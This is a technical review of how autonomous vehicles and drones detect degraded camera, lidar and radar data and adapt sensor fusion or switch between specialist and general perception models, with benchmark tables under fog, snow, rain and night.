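Another option is to require alarms from two sensors at once. With twelve independent detectors that each have a 1 percent false-alarm rate, this lowers the overall rate to 0.6 percent, but the monitor would miss most faults that affect a single sensor. Detectors that check for disagreement between sensors add more tests. Twelve sensors form 66 pairs, although only pairs with overlapping views are worth comparing.

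### Results with artificial corruption

Most recent benchmarks corrupt clean driving data in software, so researchers can compare the same scenes with and without the corruption. They measure the perception model's accuracy and do not test whether a monitor would raise an alarm, but they indicate which changes a monitor most needs to catch.

*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six object detectors and four models that draw road maps on nuScenes data damaged in 16 ways, each at three strengths. On average, the object detectors kept between 55 and 67 percent of their scores on clean data. The detector with the best clean score kept 62 percent, so a developer cannot infer robustness from results on clean data.

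Lost camera views, lost camera frames and incomplete lidar echoes each had little effect on their own, but incomplete echoes combined with either camera fault caused substantial losses. A monitor that ignores faults with little immediate effect would therefore miss the first fault in a dangerous combination. The object detectors' scores also stayed steady in the first two strengths of fog, down to a visibility of 150 metres, but fell sharply at 50 metres. Frozen frames likewise had little effect at first and then caused a sudden drop. Snow was the worst condition for the map models, reducing their mean average precision from between 62.5 and 74.3 on clean data to between 19 and 24.

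Zhang and colleagues simulated five kinds of weather and lighting on nuScenes. The table gives the mean average precision of a camera-only detector (DETR3D), a lidar-only detector (CenterPoint) and a fusion model (BEVFusion) under the strongest version of each condition.

| Condition | Camera only | Lidar only | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 |
| Night | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
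| Low sun and glare | 18.7 | 54.3 | 56.3 |
| Fog | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rain | 14.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Snow | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

At night, the camera-only detector lost nearly all of its score while the fusion model lost less than five points, so a strong sensor again hid the failure of a weak one. All three models performed very poorly in snow. At the second-highest snow severity, the fusion model scored 7.0 and the lidar-only detector 11.9. Because the models have different designs, the differences between their scores do not measure the effect of fusion alone. *MambaFusion* (2026) also reports that its fusion method is weakest in snow, and attributes this to snow degrading both sensors.

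Artificial tests can make common-mode failure look rarer than it is. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticises earlier work for damaging only the camera data or only the lidar data, and damages both equally in some of its own tests. Similarly, bad weather in the driving simulator CARLA mainly affects camera images and leaves lidar and radar data close to ideal, according to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026). A disagreement detector would look better in this simulator than on the road, because simulated fog creates a difference between camera and lidar that real fog may not.

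### Results in real weather

Park and colleagues used K-Radar, a public collection of 58 recordings with camera, lidar and radar in different kinds of weather. They sorted the recordings by how much rain, snow or fog blocked the camera's view. The view was clear in 21, partly blocked in 28 and completely blocked in 9. They tested two lidar-radar models, L4DR and 3D-LRF, with and without camera images. The table gives the average precision for cars.

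| Model and sensors | Clear view | Partly blocked | Completely blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera added | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |

Even without camera input, the two models scored 18 and 30 points lower in the recordings where the camera's view was completely blocked. A blocked lens cannot affect a model that doesn't use the camera, so these drops are the best evidence here of common-mode failure. Adding the useless images lowered the scores by another 3 and 13 points, though a version that learned to discount unreliable parts of the image avoided nearly all of this extra loss.

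The recordings also differ in roads and traffic, so weather may not explain the whole gap. For example, L4DR without a camera scored 76.8 in normal weather and 89.7 in fog, though fog is unlikely to have made the cars easier to detect. The results also do not show how much of the loss came from lidar and how much from radar. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* cites evidence that rain and fog hardly affect radar, which would make lidar the main source of the losses in those conditions.

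Real snow can even coincide with better detection. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five lidar detectors on two collections of winter driving data, one from Michigan and one from Canada. In both, the detectors found cars more accurately as snowfall increased. Removing the snowflakes from the Michigan scans improved the scores further, by 6.7 percent on average, so falling snow did some harm. But cars in heavier snow also returned more lidar points, probably because snow on a car makes it larger and scatters light back from surfaces that would otherwise reflect it away. The benefit of these extra points outweighed the harm from the snowflakes.

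This does not contradict the K-Radar results, in which L4DR without a camera scored 53.8 in heavy snow, because Yang and Bos compared heavier with lighter snow and had no clear-weather recordings from the same places. They also evaluated only cars, and pedestrians may not become easier to detect in heavier snow. Still, a monitor that counts stray lidar points would raise its strongest alarms in the recordings where the model found cars most reliably. Artificial snow would not have revealed this problem, because simulations usually add snowflakes to the air but don't cover the cars with snow.

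### Identifying the sensor that changed

A single alarm is rarely enough to identify its cause, but the pattern of alarms across sensors can narrow down the possible causes. The table lists the patterns to expect from a camera and a lidar in idealised cases.

| Cause | Camera's own detector | Lidar's own detector | Disagreement detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the camera lens | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
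| Nightfall | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Lidar out of alignment | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Frozen camera image | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Fog that affects both equally | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Unfamiliar landscape | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |

Every pattern in the table fits two causes, so the system needs more evidence to tell them apart. It can use a clock to tell nightfall from dirt, repeated frames to tell a frozen camera from a misaligned lidar, and a visibility sensor to tell fog from an unfamiliar landscape. Identifying the cause matters because a backup sensor can replace a faulty one, as Ferreira and colleagues note, but may be no better than the original if the environment has changed.

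The extent of the degradation can also help distinguish a changed environment from a sensor fault. *SARFusion* (2026) observes that weather and lighting often affect the whole scene, while local sensor failures may affect only some objects. A patch of dirt on the lens also stays in the same part of the image as the drone moves. Extent doesn't help when condensation covers the entire lens, and some cases belong to both categories, such as snow on a lens, which is a sensor fault caused by the weather.

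A third sensor lets the system use a majority vote to identify a likely fault. If the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, and those two agree, the camera is probably at fault. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) represents such comparisons as a diagnostic graph, which links each check to the components it tests. One check might compare the obstacles detected by the lidar and the camera, and another might test whether the camera is tracking enough points to estimate the vehicle's motion. Software can then search for the faults that best explain the failed checks.

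A majority vote can also reject the sensor that is right. In dense fog, the camera and the lidar may both report an empty road while the radar correctly reports a car, and the vote would reject the radar. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) explains this problem with a theory developed for multiprocessor computers, where several faulty units can give wrong results that agree with each other. In that theory, units test one another, and identifying up to t faulty units requires at least 2t + 1 units in total, which means at least three for one fault and five for two. Adding sensors does not help if the same fog affects most of them.

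Per-sensor detectors can correct the vote in this example. If the camera and lidar data have both moved away from their reference sets and the radar data have not, the system has a reason to trust the radar. It loses that reason if the radar data have changed as well, or if the radar does not cover that part of the road. The system then cannot determine from the data whether the road is empty, and the vehicle has to slow down until it is close enough to detect any obstacle reliably.

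## Changing how much each sensor counts

A system with a degraded sensor can sometimes keep running with the same perception model by relying more on its other sensors. A drone with a wet camera lens, for example, could detect obstacles mainly by radar. How well this works depends partly on where the software combines the sensors' data.

### Early, middle and late fusion

Early fusion combines the sensors' raw data, or features from the first layers of a network, and a single network processes the result. That network can use faint evidence from several sensors together, such as a few radar returns that coincide with a blurred shape in the image. But noise from a degraded sensor also enters the shared features, and later layers cannot easily remove it.

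In middle fusion, each sensor has its own network, and the software combines the features these networks produce, often on an overhead map. The software can give one sensor's features less weight, either everywhere or only where that sensor's data is poor. The features have to line up, so a misaligned sensor still causes errors.

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the lists of detected objects. It can ignore one sensor's list without affecting the others. However, late fusion takes more computation and misses objects that are too faint for any single detector to find.

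*HydraFusion* (Malawade, Mortlock and Al Faruque, 2022) compared early and late fusion on RADIATE, a public dataset of real driving that includes snow, rain, fog and night. With radar and lidar, early fusion had a mean average precision of 71.6. Late fusion scored 65.3, lower than the 69.4 for radar alone. Adding two cameras raised late fusion to 71.2, but it then took 84 milliseconds per input on a car computer, compared with 37 for early fusion of the same sensors.

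### Weighting sensors by their accuracy

Suppose two sensors measure the same distance, with independent errors that average zero. The most accurate weighted average gives each reading a weight proportional to the inverse of its error variance:

estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the readings, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their errors. The variance of the estimate is 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

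If a drone's camera has a standard deviation of 1 metre and its radar 2 metres, the camera gets a weight of 0.8 and the radar 0.2. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.89 metres, slightly lower than the camera's alone.

Malawade and colleagues give raindrops on a lens as an example of how a camera becomes overconfident. Suppose the rain raises the camera's standard deviation to 10 metres, but the software still uses 1 metre. If the radar correctly reads 40 metres and the camera reads 50, the software estimates 48 metres and reports a standard deviation of 0.89 metres. The estimate's true standard deviation is about 8 metres, four times the radar's 2 metres. With the correct value for the camera, its weight would drop to 0.04 and the estimate would be 40.4 metres.

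No choice of weights can correct an error that the sensors share, such as the same fog bias in both readings.

### How a gate chooses between sensors

Neural networks rarely give a reliable error variance, so many fusion systems learn the weights instead and set them with a component called a gate. A soft gate gives each option a weight between 0 and 1 and adds up the weighted features. A hard gate selects some options and discards the rest.

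HydraFusion uses a hard gate. A small network for each type of sensor turns the raw data into features, and the gate uses all of these features to predict the error of each of seven detectors, called branches. Four branches use a single sensor (the left camera, the right camera, the lidar or the radar), and three use a combination. The system runs the three branches with the lowest predicted errors and merges their detections. Where boxes overlap, it keeps the one with the highest confidence score and lowers the scores of the others. The researchers trained the branches first, then trained the gate to predict each branch's measured error.

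This system scored 81.3 on RADIATE, almost ten points more than the best fixed combination of sensors. All seven branches together, with the same merging method, scored about 66. With a method that deletes overlapping boxes, the three selected branches scored 78.5, but the paper gives two different scores for all seven, 63.6 and 75.8. Selection could therefore have added about 15 points with that method, or less than 3. The test set seems to have been small, since the published selection rates are all multiples of 1/151.

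### A separate choice for each object

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes MoME, a model with three decoders, the parts of the network that turn features into boxes. One decoder uses camera features, one uses lidar features and one uses both. The gate picks a decoder separately for each candidate object, based only on the features around that object's position. If the lidar covers only the road ahead, the model can still use it there and rely on the cameras elsewhere.

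The three decoders' confidence scores were not on the same scale and were a poor basis for choosing among them. When the researchers ran all three decoders and kept the most confident result, the score on clean data was 33.4, compared with 70.3 for CMT, the single-decoder model that MoME builds on.

MoME's gate was trained with the lidar data removed from a third of the examples and the camera data removed from another third, so the correct decoder was known in every case. The table gives the mean average precision of CMT and MoME on nuScenes with simulated failures and weather, and the share of candidates that MoME's gate sent to each decoder.

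| Condition | CMT | MoME | Both sensors | Lidar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 70.3 | 71.2 | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| Lidar removed | 38.3 | 42.5 | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| Cameras removed | 61.7 | 63.6 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Lidar covers only the front 120 degrees | 43.9 | 50.6 | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Mud on the camera images | 65.0 | 65.6 | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Fog | 66.3 | 67.9 | 99% | 0% | 1% |
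| Snow | 62.6 | 63.5 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Low sun | 63.6 | 65.2 | 94% | 0% | 6% |

MoME's gate responded strongly to missing data but hardly at all to weather. This may be appropriate, because two weakened sensors can work better together than either one alone. But it means switching between sensors explains little of MoME's advantage over CMT in bad weather. On real night recordings, MoME had almost no advantage, scoring 43.0 to CMT's 42.8.

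### Weights based on weather or disagreement

A gate can also estimate the driving conditions and set the weights to suit them. In *CAFuser*, Brödermann, Sakaridis and colleagues (2024) trained a network to summarise the weather and lighting from the camera image, guided by written descriptions of each scene. The summary then controls how the model combines data from the camera, lidar, radar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. They tested the model on MUSES, a collection of 2,500 real scenes in clear weather, rain, snow and fog, by day and night.

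In a simple version with one weight per sensor, the camera's average weight fell from 68 percent on clear days to 48 percent on foggy nights. This improved accuracy only slightly. Panoptic quality, a 0 to 100 score for finding and outlining objects and background, was 59.4, compared with 59.1 for equal weights. Making the final version aware of the conditions raised its score from 59.3 to 59.7. Adding a lidar to the camera had raised the score by 3.0, so adding a sensor helped much more than adjusting the weights.

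Mohammed, Ibrahim and Omar (2025), in *FDSNet*, use the disagreement between sensors to choose the fusion stage. In every cell of the overhead map, their model compares each sensor's features f(m) with the average μ over all the sensors. The disagreement score is

average of ‖f(m) − μ‖², over all sensors m and all cells.

Below a threshold of 0.5, the model uses middle fusion and averages the features. Above it, the model uses late fusion and weights each sensor's detections by their confidence. On nuScenes with camera, lidar and radar, middle fusion alone scored 73.2, late fusion alone 74.3 and switching 75.9. The researchers chose the threshold on the same validation data they used for these scores. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, switching scored 74.2 and 74.8, so a poorly chosen threshold would lose most of the gain.

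The experiments included no simulated sensor failures, so the result does not show how the method handles them. Like other disagreement detectors, the score does not identify the faulty sensor and can miss fog that blinds all the sensors alike. In late fusion, confidence weighting would favour an overconfident sensor. The score also covers the whole map, so a fault in a small area barely changes it.

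### Training with sensors removed

A fusion model can learn to cope with a missing sensor if developers remove one at random from some of its training examples. Zhang and colleagues, whose tests showed that the accuracy of standard fusion models collapsed without lidar, removed the lidar from a quarter of the examples and the cameras from another quarter. The table gives BEVFusion's mean average precision on nuScenes after different kinds of training.

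| Training | All sensors | Lidar removed | Cameras removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| Random removal | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| Random removal with gates, all parts trained at once | 41.6 | 4.8 | 38.9 |
| Random removal with gates, trained in stages | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

Random removal alone cost almost 11 points in normal conditions. It even lowered the score without cameras, which it should have improved.

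The last two rows add two soft gates. One blends the image features that the model places on the map using lidar with those it places without lidar. The other adjusts every element of the combined features. In the staged version, the researchers first trained the camera path alone, then the gates with the rest of the network fixed, and finally everything together in small steps. This removed the drop in performance in normal conditions. Without lidar, the model then roughly matched the camera-only detector's score of 32.6.

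The order of training therefore mattered at least as much as the gates. Other designs also avoid a large drop in performance on clean data. CMT, for example, was trained with sensors removed and still scores 70.3. *MambaFusion* removed sensors with a probability of 15 percent and kept 85 percent of its precision without cameras and 67 percent without lidar.

### Failures absent from training

These gains depend on which failures the training includes. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the cameras during training, their staged model scored 5.2 instead of 32.8 when tested without lidar. Removing the lidar from a tenth of the training examples raised the score to 22.1.

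A damaged sensor can also do more harm than a missing one. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) tested MoME on 21 kinds of simulated damage. Under lidar crosstalk, in which signals from other lidars add false points, MoME's score fell from 71.2 to 10.8. It scored 42.4 with no lidar at all, so ignoring the damaged lidar would have raised its score by more than 30 points. Its gate had probably learned to detect an absent lidar but not a misleading one. In fog, rain and snow of the same moderate strength, MoME scored between 64.0 and 68.6, so its training prepares it for some kinds of damage.

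*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that leading fusion models for segmenting lidar scenes lose 5 to 16 points of panoptic quality when sensors fail or calibration drifts. A model that estimates the camera's reliability lost only 1.2 points when sensors failed, compared with about 5 for a strong competing model.

Thai and colleagues propose repairing damaged features instead of giving them less weight, using small added networks that correct each sensor's features before fusion. The rest of the detector stays unchanged. On KITTI, another driving dataset, this raised one detector's precision in artificial snow from 34.6 to 54.7 and barely changed its score on clean data. The method raised MoME's score under crosstalk only to 16.3, and it did not help when the lidar was missing because there were no lidar features to correct.

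### A gate that reads degraded data

A gate usually takes the same data as the models it chooses between, so a fault that causes errors in the models can cause errors in the gate too. CAFuser infers the weather from the camera image, and the camera is one of the sensors that fog and darkness affect most. Degraded data can still reveal the problem, and CAFuser did reduce the camera's weight on foggy nights. But if the camera froze on an image of a clear morning, nothing in that image would cause the gate to reduce the camera's weight.

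Gates also detect some faults much better than others. *REDACT* (2026) tested a gate for a robot that crosses terrain using depth images. The number of image regions the gate flagged separated damaged from clean images with an AUROC of 0.95 when vines blocked the view, but 0.51, no better than guessing, when random noise covered the image. This failure did little harm because the robot coped well with noise even with the gate turned off.

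A gate that finds the changed data may still discard the wrong parts of it. In *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators* (2026), vehicles share camera features, and a gate removes the map cells where a partner's features look most abnormal. The gate located changed cells fairly well, but in all 24 comparisons removing them gave worse results than removing the same number at random, so the most abnormal features were not necessarily the harmful ones.

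Many soft gates also cannot reject every sensor at once, because their weights always add up to 1, like the class probabilities in a softmax classifier. If snow blinds every sensor, the gate still divides the full weight among them, so the system needs a separate rule for starting the fallback.

One remedy is to give the gate information from outside the perception model, such as sensor self-tests, weather reports, maps or the time of day. Malawade and colleagues tested this with a fixed table that ranked the branches for seven contexts, including city, snow, fog and night. They took the context from the dataset's labels. When the system could run only one branch, the table scored 77.6 and the learned gates scored about 67. With three branches, the table scored 76.4 and the best learned gate scored 81.3.

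The one-branch result is encouraging, but it overstates the benefit of outside information because the labels were always correct, whereas a regional weather report may miss a patch of fog. Part of the gap also came from the learned gates' training goal. A hypothetical gate that knew each branch's true error in advance scored at most 75.6 with one branch, so the branch with the lowest error did not always have the best precision.

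Zhang and colleagues tested simple checks on the raw lidar data, such as the number of points or the share of directions with any returns. These checks depend on the lidar but not on the network's features. Using them to set the first gate's weight gave average scores of 44.6 to 45.1 across five sensor failures, compared with 48.9 for the learned gate and 39.1 for the best fixed setting. The simple checks therefore provided more than half of the learned gate's improvement over the best fixed setting, although the researchers had trained the rest of the model to work with the learned gate.

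Fraunhofer IKS's *New approach to mitigate the unknown environmental impact on perception* (2023) describes software that uses outside information and learns how conditions such as rain, snow and fog affect each perception component. The software then adjusts the fusion to suit the conditions. The German research institute reports a tenfold improvement in reliability in a driving case study, but its announcement does not define the measure.

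Outside signals also miss some faults. A weather report cannot show that there is mud on a lens, and a self-test may pass a lidar that works but points in the wrong direction. Outside signals are most useful where a gate's own input is least reliable. In the crosstalk test, for example, a self-test that detected the interference could have made MoME ignore the lidar, which would have raised its score from 10.8 to about 42.

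## When a specialised model does better than a general one

A gate can choose between whole models as well as between sensors. A drone could carry one detector for clear air and another for fog, but switching helps only if the fog specialist does better in fog than a general model. In most direct comparisons, the general model has done better, even in the specialist's own condition. A specialist could still plausibly do better because it has only one kind of image to learn, and the anti-drone detector of Levy Birkental and colleagues lost some accuracy in clear air when it was also trained on fog.

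### Fog, night, rain and snow

In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) compared specialised and general models on 4,006 street images they had recorded in Switzerland in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. For each of four network designs, they trained four specialists, one per condition, on 400 images each, and one general model on all 1,600. The networks assigned every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or person.

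The usual score for this task is the mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class, the intersection over union is

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN the number it misses. The mIoU is the average over all classes, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Network | Training | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All conditions |
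|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | Specialists | 70.8 | 63.2 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 70.9 |
| HRNet | General | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Specialists | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 69.6 |
| DeepLabv3+ | General | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| RefineNet | Specialists | 63.6 | 52.2 | 66.4 | 62.5 | 62.8 |
| RefineNet | General | 65.7 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| DeepLabv2 | Specialists | 52.2 | 45.4 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
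| DeepLabv2 | General | 54.5 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 57.1 | 55.3 |

The general model scored higher in 14 of the 16 comparisons within a single condition. The specialists scored higher only with DeepLabv3+ in snow, by 0.9 points, and DeepLabv2 at night, by 0.1, and differences that small could be chance. The last column gives the specialists' score with every image sent to the right specialist, as a perfect gate would do. The general model still scored higher with all four designs, so a better gate could not have put the specialists ahead.

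Sakaridis and colleagues take this as a hint that the networks are large enough to learn all four conditions at once. Another possible explanation is the amount of data, because each general model saw four times as many images as each specialist. In the same paper, DeepLabv2 scored 47.1 after training on 100 images of mixed conditions, 49.3 after 200 and 55.3 after all 1,600, a gain of about two points per doubling. At that rate, it would have scored about 51 with 400 mixed images, whereas the four specialists, trained on 400 images each, scored 54.9 together. Specialising therefore probably helped when each model had the same number of images, but pooling all the images helped slightly more.

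A developer with 1,600 labelled images can train one general model on all of them, but would have to divide them to train four specialised models. Adding more labelled images is slow, since labelling each one took 3.3 hours on average.

Training for bad weather did not reduce HRNet's accuracy in good weather either. On Cityscapes, a collection of clear-weather street images, HRNet scored 80.4 when trained on Cityscapes alone and 81.2 when trained on both Cityscapes and the bad-weather collection ACDC. On ACDC, the joint model scored 74.8, almost the same as the 75.0 of the model trained only on ACDC. Training for bad weather therefore does not always reduce accuracy in clear air, as it did for the anti-drone detector, and developers have to measure the effect on their own system.

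### Smaller networks

If size explains these results, specialists should do better when the networks are small and have less room to learn several conditions. Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026), in *LiDSeg*, made the comparison with six networks designed to run in real time on small onboard computers. Five have between 5 and 12 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the sixth, HRNet, has 66 million. Each network has an added branch that learns from pairs of clear and artificially foggy images to extract features that fog hardly changes.

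The general versions still beat the specialists in every condition. With SeaFormer-B, an 11-million-parameter network, the general model scored 76.0 to the specialist's 75.4 in fog, 54.7 to 52.0 at night, 69.1 to 67.5 in rain and 70.8 to 69.2 in snow. The largest gap for any network was 12 points, at night. The researchers used ACDC's images, so each specialist again had only a quarter as much data from real bad weather as the general model. The experiment therefore shows that small networks can learn several conditions, but it does not isolate the effect of size.

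The added branch also weakens the case for a separate fog model. The ordinary version of DDRNet, another of the six networks, scored 77.8 in clear air and 56.1 in dense artificial fog. The version with the branch scored 76.9 and 74.1, so a separate fog model could improve on it only a little. But this test used the same kind of artificial fog as the training, and real fog varies more.

### Day, night and the hours between

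Scarce training data does not explain every case in which a specialised model does worse than a general one. In *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026) trained day and night detectors on about 25,000 images each from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving video. They also trained a general model on both sets. They ran eight experiments with different versions of YOLO, a family of fast object detectors. The table gives the mean average precision for the experiment that used YOLOv7x pretrained on everyday photographs.

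| Model | Day | Night | Dawn and dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 60.8 | 57.1 | 60.1 |
| Day specialist | 60.5 | 50.4 | 58.9 |
| Night specialist | 51.3 | 54.8 | 52.3 |
| Both specialists with a gate | 60.8 | 55.0 | 59.4 |

At night, the general model did better than the night specialist in all eight experiments, by 2.1 to 4.0 points. By day, the day specialist did better than the general model in four experiments, by at most 0.4 points, and worse in four, by at most 0.7. Training on day images therefore clearly helped detection at night, while training on night images added little by day. Perhaps a network learns shapes from the day images that it can then recognise in poor light.

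No model had trained on images from dawn or dusk. The general model beat both specialists on these images in seven of the eight experiments, leading the day specialist by 0.9 to 1.6 points and the night specialist by 7 to 11. In the eighth, which used the large YOLOv9-E, the day specialist won by 1.5 points. A drone with one specialist for clear air and another for dense fog would have a similar problem in thin mist, whereas a general model would at least have trained on both conditions.

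Pavlitska and colleagues also combined the two specialists with a soft gate. The gate takes features from both detectors as input, and the system multiplies the detectors' raw outputs by the gate's weights before merging overlapping boxes. The gate learned, without time-of-day labels, to rely on the day specialist by day and the night specialist by night. At dawn and dusk it favoured the day specialist, which was the better choice. Training the gate to predict the time of day gave slightly worse detection than training it to reduce detection errors, perhaps because a label such as "night" doesn't indicate how well lit a particular street is.

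Across all the test images, the general model still beat the gated pair in seven of eight experiments. The exception was again YOLOv9-E, where the pair scored 59.2 and the general model 58.3. The pair uses twice as many parameters because both detectors run on every image. The researchers think the pair's main advantage is that engineers can see from the weights how much each specialist contributed to a result.

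### Cases in which specialists won

The strongest results for specialised models come from devices that cannot run a large model fast enough. In *Anole*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a system of 19 small vehicle detectors and a gate that chooses one for each video frame. They sorted driving images into 120 types by weather, place and time of day, and trained a network to recognise the types. They then grouped the images by that network's features, first into two clusters, then three, and so on. At each step they trained a small detector on each cluster and kept those that reached a set accuracy, until they had 19. Finally, they trained the gate on images labelled with the detectors that did well on them.

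In this design, the same image can help train several detectors because it belongs to one cluster in each round of grouping. The early rounds produce large clusters, and the later rounds produce narrower scenes. Anole therefore does not have to divide the data among its specialists as strictly as it was divided among the four ACDC specialists.

The table compares Anole with one large detector and one small detector, each trained on all the scenes. The small detector has the same design as Anole's specialised models. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

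| Test images | Anole | One large detector | One small detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other frames from the training clips | 56.4 | 50.7 | 45.9 |
| Clips that no model had seen | 48.7 | 46.6 | 41.1 |

The first row probably overstates the benefit, because neighbouring video frames are so alike that a detector can do well by memorising the clip. On unseen clips, Anole's lead over the large detector shrank from 5.7 points to 2.1. There were only six of these clips, and each system did better on three. The large detector did better on three of the four from BDD100K, which supplied most of the training clips. Anole beat the single small detector on all six, so its specialists were useful beyond the clips they were trained on.

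How the researchers divided the data mattered as much as how many models they trained. When they trained one small detector for each of their three source collections and always used the matching one, the score on unseen clips was 40.3, slightly worse than that of a single small detector. When they trained the detectors on clusters of images instead and chose the one whose cluster was closest to the new image, the score was 45.0. Human categories such as "rainy street" may not separate the images a network processes accurately from those it doesn't, and Li and colleagues found that models trained on such categories could do poorly even on scenes from their own category.

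Anole needs about 10 billion operations per image for the gate and one detector, compared with 66 billion for the large detector and 5.6 billion for the single small one. On a Jetson TX2 NX, a computer small enough for a drone, Anole took 13.9 milliseconds per image, compared with 42.9 for the large detector, and used 45 percent less power. The evaluation lacks a general model that uses 10 billion operations, which might close part of the gap. The 19 detectors don't all have to be in memory, because a few of them handle most images, and keeping five loaded was enough for stable accuracy.

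A fixed camera suits a specialised model even better, because its view hardly changes. In *Towards Automatic Model Specialization for Edge Video Analytics*, Rivas, Guim and colleagues (2021) tuned a small detector to each of ten surveillance cameras on campuses, streets and car parks. They compared each detector with a generic version tuned on other cameras in similar places. The specialised detector did better on nine of the ten cameras, by 2 to 87 percent, and its average advantage was 30 percent.

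The tenth camera's scene contained only one car, too few for the specialist to learn from, and the original detector scored 15 percent higher without any tuning. The overall comparison also favours specialists, because the generic version was trained without images from the camera under test. Testing a general model trained on all ten cameras would show how much of the specialists' advantage came from specialising rather than from having seen the place before.

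In *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019), Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues tested the pair of segmentation models that the drone in this example would carry, one for clear weather and one for fog. They trained a gate to distinguish clear street images from copies with artificial fog, then tested the system on 40 clear images and 40 images of real dense fog.

| Model | Clear | Fog | Both |
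|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-weather model | 67.2 | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| First fog model | 65.1 | 42.9 | 59.1 |
| Second fog model | 59.6 | 46.8 | 58.1 |
| Gate with clear-weather and second fog model | 67.2 | 46.8 | 62.2 |

The second fog model was better in fog but had lost more of its accuracy in clear weather. Switching avoided this loss and beat the best single model by 3.1 points. The gate's scores match those of the right specialist in both conditions, so the gate made few mistakes, if any. However, dense fog is easy to tell from clear air, and the test had no light fog.

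The experiment also lacked a general model trained for both conditions. Dai and colleagues expected that adding clear images to the fog model's training would restore its accuracy in clear weather but reduce it in fog. HRNet was later trained on both clear and bad weather with almost no loss of accuracy, which suggests that the reduction need not be large.

*survAIval* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2023) used a measure closer to road safety, the time before a person has to intervene. In a driving simulator, one driver steered while seeing only the perception model's output. A second driver saw the normal view and took over when a situation became dangerous. The researchers compared models retrained for rain, fog or night with one trained for all of them, and concluded that specialised models can improve performance and reduce training effort. This test captures mistakes that matter for driving,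 but its result also depends on the drivers, who improved with practice.

### How accurate the gate has to be

A specialist's advantage is useful only if the gate selects it at the right times. Let S be the specialist's score in its own condition, G the general model's score and W the score of the model that the gate picks by mistake. If the gate is right in a share a of cases, switching gives an average score of a · S + (1 − a) · W. It breaks even with the general model when

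a = (G − W) / (S − W) = 1 − (S − G) / (S − W).

The second form divides the specialist's lead over the general model by the loss from a mistake. If the lead is small or the loss is large, the gate must be very accurate.

Among ACDC's DeepLabv3+ models, only the snow specialist outperformed the general model, scoring 70.5 against 69.6. Sakaridis and colleagues also tested the other specialists in snow, which shows how accurate a system would be there if it selected each of the wrong ones.

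| Model picked by mistake | Its score in snow | Gate accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Rain specialist | 63.5 | 87% |
| Fog specialist | 59.1 | 92% |
| Night specialist | 49.6 | 96% |
| Clear-weather model | 42.0 | 97% |

Even a gate that is always right gains only 0.9 points. In fog, in rain and at night, the specialists do worse than the general model, so switching to them doesn't help however accurate the gate is. In the BDD100K results, the gate would need a similar accuracy in daytime, 96 percent, to match the general model. The day specialist with the largest lead was 0.4 points ahead of the general model, and choosing the night specialist by mistake would have lowered the score by 10.9 points.

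Choosing the wrong specialist may lower scores more with smaller networks. In snow, using the rain specialist instead of the snow specialist lowered DeepLabv3+'s score by 7.0 points. Leta and colleagues published such scores for four networks, and the same mistake lowered them by between 12.6 and 14.2 points. If a mistake lowers the score by 13 points, a lead of 0.9 would require a gate accuracy of 93 percent instead of 87.

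These percentages are approximate. mIoU adds up the pixels of each class over all the images before dividing, so the score on a combined set is not usually the average of the scores on its parts. In the clear and foggy experiment, switching scored 67.2 on clear images and 46.8 on foggy ones, an average of 57.0, but it scored 62.2 on the combined images. Gate errors also depend on the image. A gate is most likely to mistake snow for rain when the image looks like rain, and the rain specialist may do better on such images than its average score in snow.

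The system can reduce the risk by using the general model by default and the snow specialist only when the gate's confidence is high. A missed snow image then loses only the 0.9 points that the specialist would have added. Wrongly choosing the snow specialist can still lose far more. At night it scores 38.0 and the general model scores 60.9, so by the same rough averaging, one night image sent to the specialist cancels the gain from about 25 snow images.

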